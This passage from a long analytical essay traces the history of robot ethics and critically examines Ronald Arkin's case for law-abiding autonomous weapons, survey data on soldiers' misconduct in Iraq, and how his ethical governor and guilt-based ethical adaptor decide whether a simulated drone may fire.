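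The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, who was in San Remo, found that even there some roboticists regarded their work as purely technical and felt no moral or social responsibility for it. Others asked whether robots would respect social conventions and help people such as the elderly. A few considered longer-term questions, such as whether rich countries should develop robots differently so that poor countries would benefit.

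*Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2010) records that the meeting proposed a robot ethics committee to the Robotics and Automation Society, part of the engineers' association IEEE. The society set one up in 2004, with Paolo Dario of Pisa, Kazuo Tanie of Japan and Arkin as its members. The committee held a workshop at the society's annual conference in Barcelona in April 2005, and another followed at the 2007 conference in Rome. Arkin held this official position in civilian robot ethics two years before the Army paid him to work on the subject.

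European research money also came before the Army's. In 2005 EURON, a network of robotics researchers within the European Union's research programme, agreed to pay for a working meeting on roboethics. Veruggio planned to hold it in Rome that October, but it took place in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. The meeting produced a survey of problems called the Roboethics Roadmap. *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2010) reports that more than 50 scientists and scholars contributed to the survey.

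The civilian explanation does not explain why armed robots became prominent, although it fits the dates well. Veruggio's 2005 list of topics ran from jobs and health care to patents and legal responsibility. War appeared only under "deliberate abuse/terrorism", with the remark that war would be far less costly if nobody had to worry about human life. Veruggio and Operto explained in *Roboethics* (2006) that the Roadmap looked about ten years ahead and covered the ethics of people who design, make and use robots, not any ethics inside the machine. They considered military robots urgent and serious enough to need a separate investigation. That left the subject open for Arkin, Sparrow and others.

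Civilian roboticists later became more outspoken about weapons. According to Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation for responsible innovation, Veruggio and other researchers were calling four years after San Remo for an international debate that would lead to robot weapons being regulated, as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had been. By 2010 Veruggio was saying that no nation should decide by itself to give robots a "license to kill".

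### Machine ethics without an army

The idea of programming morality into a machine also came before the Army's grant. Rosalind Picard, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in the 1990s that the more freedom a machine has, the more it will need moral standards. In 2005 the main American society for AI research, AAAI, held a symposium on machine ethics. In the same year Allen and colleagues published the division of designs into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid that Lin and colleagues later used in the Navy's report, so in the Navy's case, at least, the military got the ideas from universities.

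But the field stayed small for a long time. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched eight databases, with no limit on dates, for ethical machines that had been built or described in enough detail to build. They found 49 papers describing 48 machines. Researchers in the field wanted to prevent harm as machines gained freedom, and some hoped to understand ethics better by having to state it precisely enough for a computer. A few thought that robots might one day behave better than people, which is also Arkin's hope for the battlefield.

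Machine ethics would probably have existed without Arkin's contract, but perhaps few people outside universities would have heard of it, since newspapers and governments have little reason to care about a program that works through a textbook dilemma. Defence money later reached this part of the field too, when armasuisse, the Swiss defence ministry's science and technology centre, paid for part of the 2020 survey.

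### Companions, patients and lost jobs

For some of the same people, concern about robots in the home arguably came before concern about military robots. Sparrow published "The March of the Robot Dogs" in 2002, about five years before "Killer Robots", and argued that giving elderly people robot companions cuts them off from the real world. Bryson received two invitations to work on robot ethics, neither from a defence agency. She wrote her next article on the subject for an October 2007 workshop in Oxford on artificial companions, and in 2010 two British research councils invited her and a couple of dozen others to work out how robots could fit into British society.

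In *On the Ethical Quandaries of a Practicing Roboticist*, written around 2007, Arkin described three parts of his own work that troubled him. The first was his research on lethal robots, which the Army was funding at the time. The second was his work for Sony, which aimed to make owners stop noticing that the robot was not alive, and perhaps to make them depend on it for life. The third was work that could put people out of jobs, in shipyards for example, and he said this had in many respects caused him more soul-searching than the other two.

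Arkin's list is the best evidence that people had reasons besides armed robots to take the subject seriously. He made the same point to a wider public in Georgia Tech's *From the Battlefield to the Bedroom*, which covers war, robot companions, sex with robots and the loss of service jobs. He credited the push for debate to the roboethics workshops, the Roadmap and the conference in Rome. According to Aarhus University's *Noel Sharkey*, Sharkey has studied the ethics of robots in child care, elder care, policing and surgery, as well as in the military, since 2006.

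But worry about robots in care did not bring the subject much attention. After the Navy's report, Bekey and his colleagues applied to the National Science Foundation to study robots in health care because Bekey thought people were neglecting the ethics of using them there. His interviewer agreed that there was no widespread discussion. If care robots had been the main reason for the change in tone, one would expect the people working on them to have noticed.

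Philosophers paid more attention to these robots in the following years. Aarhus held the first conference on "robo-philosophy" in 2014, and its organisers traced philosophers' interest to Veruggio's word and the rise of social robots (Aarhus University, *Robo-Philosophy*, 2014). The organisers were mainly interested in social robotics, so their history is also biased, in the opposite direction from Dabringer's book.

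### What the numbers can show

Tyagi and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Roboethics*, counted publications on robot ethics from 2005 to 2021. They found 1,405 documents in a database and kept 567 as relevant. An average of 7.4 a year appeared between 2005 and 2010, compared with 50.6 a year between 2017 and 2021, with a peak of 68 in 2019.

The literature grew almost sevenfold over the period of the count, but most of the growth came after the tone had already changed. The count starts a year after San Remo, so it gives no baseline for the years when the subject was supposedly a joke. The earlier count in *AI Ethics* covers the 1990s, but it is a count of titles about AI, so the two series cannot be joined. The selection of documents also looks loose, since the third most cited is about the design of an artificial hand for amputees. Tyagi and Bhatnagar also did not compare the growth with that of robotics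 publications in general, which a fair test would require.

In their citation figures, Arkin's 2009 book on governing lethal robots came second in the whole collection, with 253 citations. A 2018 article on service robots in business came first with 405, and a 2012 article on designing robots for care came fifth with 184. One military work was therefore clearly very influential, but its readers didn't necessarily accept it, since people also cite designs they think are dangerous.

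*Bibliometric Analysis of Social Robotics Research* sorted publications on how people and robots interact into clusters, and work on the ethics of robots ended up in the same cluster as work on military robots. That cluster, labelled "Military robotics and ethical issues of robots", contained only 203 publications, compared with 1,254 in the cluster on care robotics. But the larger cluster covers robots for care in general, and most of that work is presumably engineering rather than ethics.

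A more useful number would be the share of robot-ethics papers about weapons in each year from 2002 to 2010. A jump after Predator strikes became common would be evidence that armed drones influenced the field, while a jump only after Arkin's 2007 report would be evidence that his design did. Nobody seems to have published such a count, and with only a handful of papers a year, one prolific author could cause a jump.

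Conferences are another rough measure of interest. Arkin told Ubois that robotics conferences had held workshops on robot ethics in each of the previous three years. In the summer of 2007 he spoke at a conference on the social effects of technology and at one on computing and philosophy. There were more events where he could speak, including a NATO workshop on autonomy, than he had time for. He said that his colleagues had responded very favourably, but that part of their response was lip service.

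The press evidence is limited and late. In February 2009 Robohub (2009) introduced Sharkey and Arkin as experts whose often opposing views the media had widely covered. Bekey's interviewer told him that newspapers all over the world were citing the Navy's report. In DW's *Global Media Forum*, which is typical of the coverage, Sharkey says that 4,000 to 6,000 robots are operating on the ground in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that no sensing system can tell civilians from combatants. Armed robots were therefore newsworthy by about 2009, but these items cannot show how much coverage there was before Arkin's 2007 report, or whether the report increased it.

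Even a perfect count would not establish the cause, because armed drones, better AI, Arkin's design, European workshops and robot toys all arrived within about ten years, and any of them could explain an increase.

### Why armed robots changed the argument

Improvements in robots, which were Bryson's other reason, may underlie all four explanations. Arkin told Ubois that when he began in robotics, it was hard to convince anybody that a robot could do anything, but later he had to persuade people that robots could not do everything. Aibo and the Predator both depended on this progress, which would also explain why people with such different interests took up robot ethics within a few years of each other.

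Military uses then added something that robot dogs and workshops had not, most obviously death. In 2000 people could still put off deciding how to treat Cog, because Cog did nothing. But Predator drones were already killing people, and although human operators fired the missiles, it was easy to see what removing the operators would mean. Sparrow's testimony supports this directly, since he said his work changed as drones came into use.

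Armed robots also made it possible to discuss robot ethics without settling the hardest philosophical question, whether a robot could suffer or be conscious. Nobody could answer it, but people had to ask it as long as they were asking what they owed to robots. If a robot shoots a child, its consciousness hardly matters, because the child is the one wronged. Allen had struggled with listeners who thought he was asking about robot rights, a misunderstanding that is much less likely when the robots are armed.

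Civilian roboticists had begun to change the question before Arkin had a design to show, although armed robots made the shift more dramatic. Veruggio and Operto had put robot rights and consciousness aside in the Roadmap because they thought both were too far off. Veruggio later complained about having to sit through discussions of robot rights, and said that people should first secure human rights for everyone on earth. Care robots also draw attention to the person who might be harmed.

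Arkin's design also helped make robot ethics a serious subject by giving critics a specific proposal to examine. Clarke had criticised Asimov's fictional laws and Veruggio had listed issues, but neither had proposed a machine. After 2007, critics could ask how Arkin's software would recognise a civilian, or who would answer for its mistakes. The many citations to Arkin's book fit this explanation but don't prove it.

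The Army's sponsorship mattered in a similar way. Its grant was too small to create a field, but it meant that critics could no longer dismiss ethical weapons as one professor's fantasy. It also raised the question of whether doing the research was ethical. A paper on unplugging the robot Cog could not have helped to justify a weapon, but Asaro (2010), a philosopher who studies military robots, warned that philosophers who join the debate have to consider whether others could use their work to justify some terrible new one.

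Defence agencies had practical reasons to keep funding research on robot ethics. *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2017), written for the Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse, is a checklist for rating a robot green, amber or red on a series of criteria. The more amber and red ratings a robot gets, the more justification a buyer needs for using it. One stated purpose was to help the Swiss avoid the damage to their reputation, or the costly assessments, that could result from buying ethically troublesome systems.

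Bryson's explanation is therefore accurate about her own paper and partly right about the field. The San Remo meeting, the committee, the Roadmap and the symposium on machine ethics all came before the contracts, so they would have happened anyway. But Sparrow wrote "Killer Robots" after learning how much robotics research the military funded, and so many newspapers probably would not have been interested without armed drones. Military robots probably did more to make the subject serious than the small sums the Army and Navy spent on studying their ethics.

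## The case for robots that obey the laws of war

Arkin made a humanitarian case for armed autonomous robots. He argued that they could obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, and that fewer civilians would then die. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he presented this idea as a hypothesis, called his laboratory's first steps "very preliminary" and said it was too early to tell whether they would succeed. He nevertheless wrote in the same article that he was convinced robots could behave more ethically than soldiers.

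Arkin did not expect robots to be perfect. Suppose soldiers clearing a town would wrongly kill ten civilians, and robots doing the same job would kill four by mistake. His argument favours sending the robots.

### Why a robot might do better

The argument starts from the belief that autonomous weapons are coming anyway. In his essay on the ethical quandaries of his work, Arkin wrote that the technology he had helped create was moving into warfare "with or without my participation". If so, a roboticist who refuses to take part does not stop the weapons from being developed and gives up the chance to make them lawful.

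But Arkin did not think the weapons were strictly inevitable. He told Ubois that an international ban was conceivable, since countries had already banned blinding lasers and dumdum bullets, which expand inside the body, but he did not expect one soon. His own work could also make a ban less likely, because governments have less reason to ban a weapon if a leading roboticist thinks it may save civilians.

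He chose to work on war robots rather than, say, babysitting robots because the laws of war already state what is acceptable. As he told Ubois, the hard part for a robot or a soldier is understanding the situation well enough to apply the laws.

Arkin thought that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, for several reasons. The reason that depends least on new technology is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching fast may fire before he knows whether the driver is a bomber or a father hurrying to hospital. A robot could wait, and if it waited too long, the army would lose a machine. "A robot being destroyed means nothing from my perspective," Arkin said. The argument is weaker if soldiers are standing beside the robot, because waiting would put them at risk.

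A robot also feels no anger or fear. Arkin added that it need not be subject to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into what they already believe. His example was the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Some believe scenario fulfilment was part of the cause. However, software can make a similar mistake without stress. A program with no category for an off-course airliner will put it into some other category.

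His remaining reasons were that robots might have better sensors, such as radar that works through walls, could combine information from many sources faster than a person, and could report any crimes they saw while serving alongside soldiers. Several of his reasons support using robots but not letting them decide whom to kill. An unarmed robot could report crimes, and a remote-controlled robot would protect its operator from danger, so the operator would have no need to shoot first.

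Arkin replied that distance creates its own danger, because people who kill from far away can stop thinking of their targets as human. He cited press reports that blamed drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan. The reply is fair, but it also weakens his case, because a drone operator in Nevada is not afraid for his life. Some civilians therefore die for reasons that a robot's lack of fear would not remove.

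### What soldiers in Iraq reported

Arkin's main evidence that soldiers break the laws of war was the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The team surveyed troops in Iraq between late August and early October 2006. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines took part. The anonymous survey was the first in the series to ask about battlefield ethics.

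Lin and colleagues had already cited its finding that about 10% of the troops admitted mistreating civilians. Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, the military's own news report, explained that this meant stealing from civilians, damaging their property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking them. More than a third thought that torture should be permissible to save a comrade's life, and Arkin quoted a further finding that 17% would treat all civilians as insurgents. Soldiers and Marines differed on some questions:

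| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that civilians deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 55% | 40% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation without knowing how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels. This fits Arkin's argument well, since a robot does not get angry.

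The acting Army surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that anger was normal after seeing friends killed, and that the troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them. But one in ten said they had mistreated civilians.

The percentages are rough. Officials told HuffPost that they had chosen the units with the most exposure to combat, so the results probably make the whole force look worse than it was. Published figures from the survey also differ, and it is unclear why. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 44%, not 55%, as the share of soldiers who would report a comrade for injuring or killing a civilian. It also says 13% had damaged property unnecessarily, which is more than the 10% usually quoted for all kinds of mistreatment. A second survey of 2,195 soldiers in 2007 produced results close to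 the paper's figures for the first, so the problem was not confined to a single month.

Self-reports have other weaknesses. Some people will hide what they did even in an anonymous survey, and each soldier had to judge whether kicking a civilian had been "necessary".

More importantly for Arkin, the questions that Warner and colleagues list about a soldier's own conduct cover insults, property, hitting and kicking, and whether the unit bent or ignored its rules of engagement, but not killing. The researchers kept to milder and partly subjective questions to encourage honest answers. The survey therefore does not show how many civilians American troops killed unlawfully, or whether any of the respondents did so. A soldier who said he would not report a killing may never have seen one. The survey is fairly good evidence that many soldiers would tolerate war crimes, but much weaker evidence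 of how often they commit the worst ones.

Arkin also cited a study of Vietnam veterans. In it, all the men who had been in heavy combat had seen atrocities or had committed or helped with killing civilians, as had a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat. But these figures combine witnesses and participants, so a massacre that a hundred men watched would count a hundred times.

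He also cited a Second World War study in which only 15% of about 400 soldiers had fired at the enemy, although 80% had had the chance. He presented this as a human failing. But reluctance to shoot can protect a civilian whom a soldier has mistaken for an enemy, and a robot would not have it unless somebody programmed it in.

### What people would accept from a robot

Arkin and his student Lilia Moshkina ran an opinion survey for the Army that asked whether people would accept a robot that followed the same rules as a soldier (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007, *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*). They could not afford to mail questionnaires to a random sample, so they advertised the survey with leaflets at robotics conferences, posts on MySpace and in newsgroups, and mentions at Arkin's talks. Articles in *The Economist* and *Der Spiegel* brought in more people. Moshkina and Arkin also wrote to 268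 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, and 13 replied.

Of the 517 people who responded, 430 gave answers complete enough to use. Of these, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 had military experience and 69 had worked in policymaking, with some overlap. The other 116 had none of this experience and counted as the general public. Many who didn't finish stopped when they reached the questions about using soldiers and robots in war. Moshkina and Arkin thought the subject had made these people uncomfortable. If so, the results would overstate how willing people were to accept lethal robots.

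Acceptance depended on the job. For scouting, 85% accepted an autonomous robot, nearly as many as accepted a soldier. For direct combat, 40% accepted an autonomous robot, 68% a robot under a soldier's control, and 81% a soldier. When the questions mentioned taking human life, acceptance fell further, to an average across open warfare and covert operations of 33% for an autonomous robot, 56% for a remote-controlled one, and 68% for a soldier.

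Respondents were to assume that the robot obeyed the same rules as a soldier, so many of them evidently wanted more than obedience. Some may have thought that no machine should decide to kill, an objection that Arkin's argument does not address. Others may not have believed the assumption. When asked about the effects of using robots in war, 67% were seriously concerned about the risk to civilians, while 53% saw saving civilian lives as a major benefit. But respondents were not asked about the robot Arkin hoped for, one that follows the rules better than soldiers do, so the survey cannot show that people would reject it.

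Respondents also disagreed with part of his reasoning about emotions. Three-quarters did not want a military robot to feel anger, as he would have expected, but 59% thought sympathy would be useful. A machine without emotions has no urge to take revenge, but also none of the pity that might make a soldier hold his fire when the law lets him shoot.

Moshkina and Arkin then asked who would be responsible for a lethal mistake. The table gives the share who held each party responsible to a significant or very significant extent:

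| Party | Soldier's mistake | Remote-controlled robot's mistake | Autonomous robot's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soldier | 86% | 89% | not asked |
| Senior military authorities | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Politicians | 44% | 48% | 58% |
| The robot's designer | not asked | 40% | 71% |
| The robot | not asked | 18% | 41% |

When no soldier controlled the robot, respondents blamed everyone else more, and the designer much more. Those with military experience blamed the designer of an autonomous robot about as much as they blamed senior officers. A roboticist who makes a weapon more autonomous should therefore expect more of the blame when it goes wrong.

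The sample was self-selected, and over half of it came from robotics, the group that Moshkina and Arkin thought they had covered best. Even within that group, those who grew up in the United States were more willing than those who grew up elsewhere to accept both soldiers and robots in lethal situations.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Critics object that Arkin compares an imaginary robot with real soldiers at their worst. The soldiers come from units that fought hard in a violent year of the Iraq war, while the robot has only the qualities its designers hope to give it. A fair test would give both the same mission and count the civilians each wrongly harmed. It would also have to include soldiers who behaved well, as most of those in the 2006 survey said they had.

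Arkin's claim withstands this objection if the claim is only that civilians would be safer where a robot did better than soldiers in comparable circumstances. But this does not show that fewer civilians would die overall. If a robot wrongly kills half as often per encounter, but armies send it into three times as many encounters, wrongful deaths rise by half. This is a real possibility, since 69% of Arkin's respondents thought that robots would make wars easier to start.

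Arkin raised this worry himself when he spoke to Ubois, and said that precision-guided weapons and other weapons that strike from a distance already had that effect. He is probably right, but in saying so he accepts that the worry is justified. He also repeated a BBC interviewer's suggestion that video from robots at the front might disgust the public and make war less likely. That would depend on armies letting the public see it.

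#### Killing on orders

A robot without anger helps most if soldiers kill civilians because they lose control. But many unlawful killings have other causes. Arkin himself listed unclear orders, weak leadership, pressure to report a high number of enemy dead, and deliberate policies of punishing or terrorising a population. He wrote that such thinking is foreign to artificial intelligence. This does not protect civilians from a commander who thinks that way, because a robot can carry out his plan without sharing his motives.

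*To Take Care of Them*, a US Army thesis by Furner, examined a case in which a superior led the killing. In spring 2007 First Sergeant Hatley decided to kill four unarmed detainees near Baghdad, and influenced others to kill as well. A law-abiding robot in his unit might have reported him, but it would not have stopped him from using his own gun.

Arkin told Ubois that an officer could misuse a robot just as he could give soldiers an unlawful order. Arkin was not very worried, because anyone who deliberately removed the robot's legal limits and sent it into action would be committing a war crime, and there should be a clear line of responsibility. That line would help in an army that wants to punish such crimes, but it would do little where the government had ordered them. Some soldiers also refuse unlawful orders, while a robot without its limits would carry them out.

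The surveys do not show how much misconduct was ordered and how much was impulsive. Warner and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of mistreating civilians was the amount of combat a soldier had seen, and that post-traumatic stress did not predict it once they took combat into account. That supports Arkin's view that the battlefield itself makes soldiers behave badly. But in the 2006 survey, a third of Marines and over a quarter of soldiers did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made clear that they must not mistreat civilians, a failure that better officers could correct without robots.

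#### Training soldiers instead

Arkin thought it unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even with training. The training programme that Warner and colleagues assessed gives some reason to doubt this. The American general commanding a division in Iraq had ordered it after the 2007 survey showed no improvement. Officers and sergeants showed their subordinates clips from war films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, then discussed with them what a soldier should do in each situation. The session took 60 to 90 minutes.

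Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training with 421 from the same brigade about three months after it:

| Soldiers who said that they | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| had damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| had hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| had seen a unit member mistreat a civilian | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| would report a comrade for injuring or killing a civilian | 41.6% | 64.4% |

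The fall in hitting and kicking could have been due to chance, but the other changes were too large for that. But there was no comparison group without the training, and the soldiers may simply have learned which answers their officers wanted. Warner and colleagues thought this unlikely because the survey was anonymous and took place months after the training. They also pointed out that in the wider 2007 survey, soldiers who had been in Iraq longer behaved worse, so time alone should not have improved behavior.

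Even after the training, more than a third of soldiers did not say they would report a comrade for injuring or killing a civilian, so Arkin could still argue that robots should do better. An army could also use both training and robots. But a future robot should be compared with a well-led soldier who has had this kind of training, which is a higher standard than the soldiers of 2006.

### Waiting until the robots are better

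Arkin responds to the charge that his robot is imaginary by saying that nobody should deploy it yet. He told Ubois that he was "not averse" to an international ban, but would not do nothing while the technology advanced. He later supported a moratorium on deploying lethal autonomous robots until they meet the standard. Unlike a permanent ban, a moratorium would let militaries deploy robots that met the standard.

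The moratorium makes his position much easier to defend, since it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the weapon. But it needs a measurable standard. "Better than soldiers" means little without a figure for how often soldiers wrongly kill civilians in a given kind of mission, and the 2006 survey does not include one. Armies would also have to let outsiders check the robot's results, or the army that wanted the weapon would decide whether it had passed.

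Armies now use software that helps them choose targets, but no public data from 2025 or 2026 appear to compare wrongful civilian deaths from those attacks with wrongful civilian deaths from similar attacks that people planned alone. Even a good comparison would test Arkin's hypothesis only indirectly, because software that suggests targets to an officer may speed up the killing without checking whether it is lawful, while Arkin's robot would have to check that itself.

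## How the ethical governor works, and whether it could work in war

Arkin's ethical governor sits between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the weapons that carry them out, and it blocks attacks that would break a rule. Arkin named it after the device James Watt added to the steam engine to keep it running within safe limits.

He set out the design in a 117-page technical report in 2007, and his students Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan helped him build the prototype. In *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Schneier (2008) recommended the report to readers of his security blog as fascinating.

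### How the software represents an attack

A robot of this kind links stimuli to responses. In a simple example from Briggs, a robot stops if it detects an obstacle and drives ahead if the path is clear. For an armed robot, each stimulus consists of a class, such as "combatant" or "noncombatant", and a number for how certain the classification is. Before the mission, somebody sets a threshold for each class. If the threshold for combatants is 0.95 and a figure on a roof scores 0.90, the robot may not fire, but it may move to get a better view.

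Arkin then sorted everything the robot could do into sets. The set $P$ contains all its possible responses, from turning left to dropping a bomb, and $P_{\text{lethal}}$ contains those that use lethal force. The permissible set, $P_{\text{l-ethical}}$, contains the lethal responses that satisfy every constraint the designers have taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. All other lethal responses belong to $P_{\text{l-unethical}}$. If the robot proposes one of these, the governor must replace it with the null response, written ø, or with a permissible action, so that the robot never carries it out.

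"Ethical" has a narrow meaning here. A robot that drove past a drowning child would pass, because the governor examines only lethal force.

Each constraint is a record in a database. The one that protects cultural property looks roughly like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Bans attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science |
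| Active | Yes |
| Logical form | The target is identified AND the target is close to a cultural landmark |

The software evaluates the logical form and uses the descriptions to show the operator which rule stopped an attack. Constraints from the laws of war stay in long-term memory from one mission to the next, and changing them requires two keys. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into short-term memory.

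Before the robot may fire, every active prohibition must be false and at least one obligation must be true. If $f_1, f_2, \dots$ are the prohibitions and $o_1, o_2, \dots$ the obligations, the condition is

$$(\neg f_1 \wedge \neg f_2 \wedge \dots) \wedge (o_1 \vee o_2 \vee \dots)$$

The obligations are necessary because the laws of war limit killing but do not require it. If the absence of a prohibition were enough reason to fire, the robot would attack every lawful target it came across. In Arkin's design, the reason to fire has to come from the rules of engagement, for example "enemy convoys must be engaged". An enemy soldier cooking his dinner is a lawful target, but if no order covers him, the robot has to leave him alone. This makes the robot more restrained than the law requires a soldier to be.

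The design is less cautious about a target's surroundings than about the target's identity. If the identity is in doubt, the certainty score falls below the threshold and the attack stops. But the cultural-property rule applies only if the software has a statement that a landmark is nearby. If the map leaves out a mosque and the sensors miss it, the rule presumably counts as false and the attack goes ahead.

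### The steps before the robot fires

The governor considers an attack only while a commander has authorised lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has accepted responsibility. It then goes through these steps for each proposal:

1. The robot's control software proposes an attack.
2. An evidence generator turns sensor readings, maps and mission orders into short statements, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility". It posts them on a shared list called the blackboard.
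3. The governor checks whether the target's identification is certain enough. If it isn't, the robot holds its fire.
4. The governor compares the statements with every active prohibition, and one match is enough to stop the attack. If the target has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, the software changes his status to noncombatant and notifies friendly troops to take him prisoner.
5. The governor looks for an obligation to attack. If there is none, the robot continues its mission without firing.
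6. A collateral damage estimator looks for a weapon and a firing position that keep civilian harm within a limit.
7. If it finds them, a component called the lethality permitter passes the attack on to the weapons. If it doesn't, the permitter blocks the attack.

The estimator starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. For every position from which that weapon would work, it checks the prohibitions again and predicts the damage to buildings and the casualties among civilians, enemies and friendly troops. It adds these into a total, labeled "carnage" in the program, and keeps the position where the total is lowest. If that total is too high given the target's importance, the estimator repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not fire.

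A table decides what is too high. Somebody rates the military necessity of the target from 1 to 5, and the table gives the civilian harm that each rating permits:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
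| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Arkin's team made up these values for the prototype. Much depends on the rating. For a target rated 5, the table permits even high collateral damage, so only the prohibitions could stop the attack.

### A funeral and a convoy

The team demonstrated the governor with a simulated drone that carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. The drone had permission to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. The targets had a military necessity of 2, so the table allowed no more than low collateral damage. To give the governor something to block, the team made the drone's control software propose an attack on every enemy it identified.

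In one demonstration, loosely modelled on a real event, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The software has identified the soldiers and the cemetery lies inside a kill zone, but the governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark and attacks near such landmarks are prohibited. The governor does this without estimating how many civilian mourners might die.

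The other demonstration uses the whole procedure. The drone identifies an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition forbids the attack, and the order to engage enemy convoys requires it, so the estimator begins to search for a weapon.

Arkin's team had given the bomb a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and the Hellfire a 20% chance. They assumed the bomb would damage buildings within 500 feet and could hurt civilians within 2,000 feet. The distances for the Hellfire were 10 and 20 feet.

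The estimator tries the bomb first. Some release positions would damage the hospital, which is prohibited. Others would damage the apartment building, which would be too much harm for a target of this importance. The estimator then finds a position that damages neither building and keeps expected civilian casualties low, so the governor permits the attack, although the people in the taxi may die.

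The team wrote that the governor minimised casualties, but it compared only different positions for the bomb. The search ends with the first weapon that passes, so the estimator never compared the bomb with the Hellfire. The missile had a danger radius of 20 feet and might well have spared the taxi. One missile would probably not have destroyed the convoy, but four would have had a 59% chance of doing so if the shots were independent. A careful commander might still prefer the bomb but would at least weigh the missiles against it, and the laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm.

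The apartment building may also have been less safe than it appears. The governor kept it outside the 500-foot circle for damage to buildings, but the circle in which civilians could be hurt was four times as wide. The team mentioned only the taxi's occupants as possible victims.

### What the team supplied by hand

In both demonstrations, the governor correctly applied rules to information that people had given it. The team labelled the hospital and the cemetery, invented the weapons' effects, rated the targets and decided how much harm was acceptable. Above all, they assumed that the drone could identify its targets.

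Arkin, Ulam and Wagner wrote in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that accurate identification amid the confusion of war was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". According to Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a synopsis of Arkin's 2009 book, his design starts from a hypothetical situation in which all the other necessary technologies exist.

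This is a normal way to do engineering research, since one team can't build everything at once. But it means the demonstrations show only that a program can follow rules of this kind. Arkin gave the Army links to videos of the demonstrations but no error rates. Error rates would not have meant much anyway, because the people who wrote the rules also wrote the scenarios.

The governor acts at the last moment, after another part of the robot has proposed an unlawful attack. Arkin also wanted to design each of the robot's behaviours to produce only permissible responses. Briggs compares this to running a steam engine: "Don't shovel too much coal to begin with!" Arkin called his ideas for doing this initial thoughts, and expected them to need more research before they could be used generally. The prototype therefore lacked this protection, and if the governor let a bad attack through, nothing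 after it would stop the attack.

### What the robot does after excessive harm

Arkin and Ulam built another component, the ethical adaptor, for attacks that the governor allows but that turn out worse than predicted. After each attack, the robot estimates the actual damage from its own sensors and from troops' reports. If the damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the adaptor increases a number that the team called guilt. Criticism from a human operator can also increase it.

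The formula comes from the psychologists Smits and De Boeck, who modelled the probability that a person feels guilty in a given situation. Arkin's team used it to calculate an amount instead:

$$\text{Guilt} = a(\beta - \theta)$$

Here $\beta$ is a weighted total of the harm and $\theta$ is a threshold set for each robot before the mission. The factor $a$ falls as the mission becomes more important, from 1 to 0.75 to 0.5. The weights in the demonstration were:

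| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualty | Infinite |
| Noncombatant casualty | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target justified, per level of misestimate | 50 |
| Damage to buildings beyond what the target justified, per level of misestimate | 25 |

In the team's example, a robot helicopter on a mission of medium importance bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. Troops then find that two civilians have died, and the helicopter's sensors show a badly damaged civilian building nearby. Each estimate was wrong by one level, and the other terms in the formula play no part. The guilt is therefore

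$$0.75 \times (2 \times 1 + 1 \times 50 + 1 \times 25) = 57.75$$

This is above the threshold for bombs, so the adaptor disables them. The helicopter attacks its next target with a Hellfire and again kills more civilians than predicted. Guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables all remaining weapons. The helicopter can still scout, but it cannot attack again until somebody reviews the mission or an operator overrides the adaptor and takes responsibility. Guilt never falls during a mission unless an operator intervenes.

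The weights have some odd consequences. A single friendly casualty disarms the robot at once, but the robot could kill 133 civilians on this mission and stay just under the maximum, at 99.75, if the governor had allowed for all the deaths in advance. The importance of the mission also counts twice, because it raises the amount of harm that the governor permits and lowers the guilt for any harm beyond that. The two deaths and the ruined building would have produced 77 points on an unimportant mission and 38.5 on a very important one.

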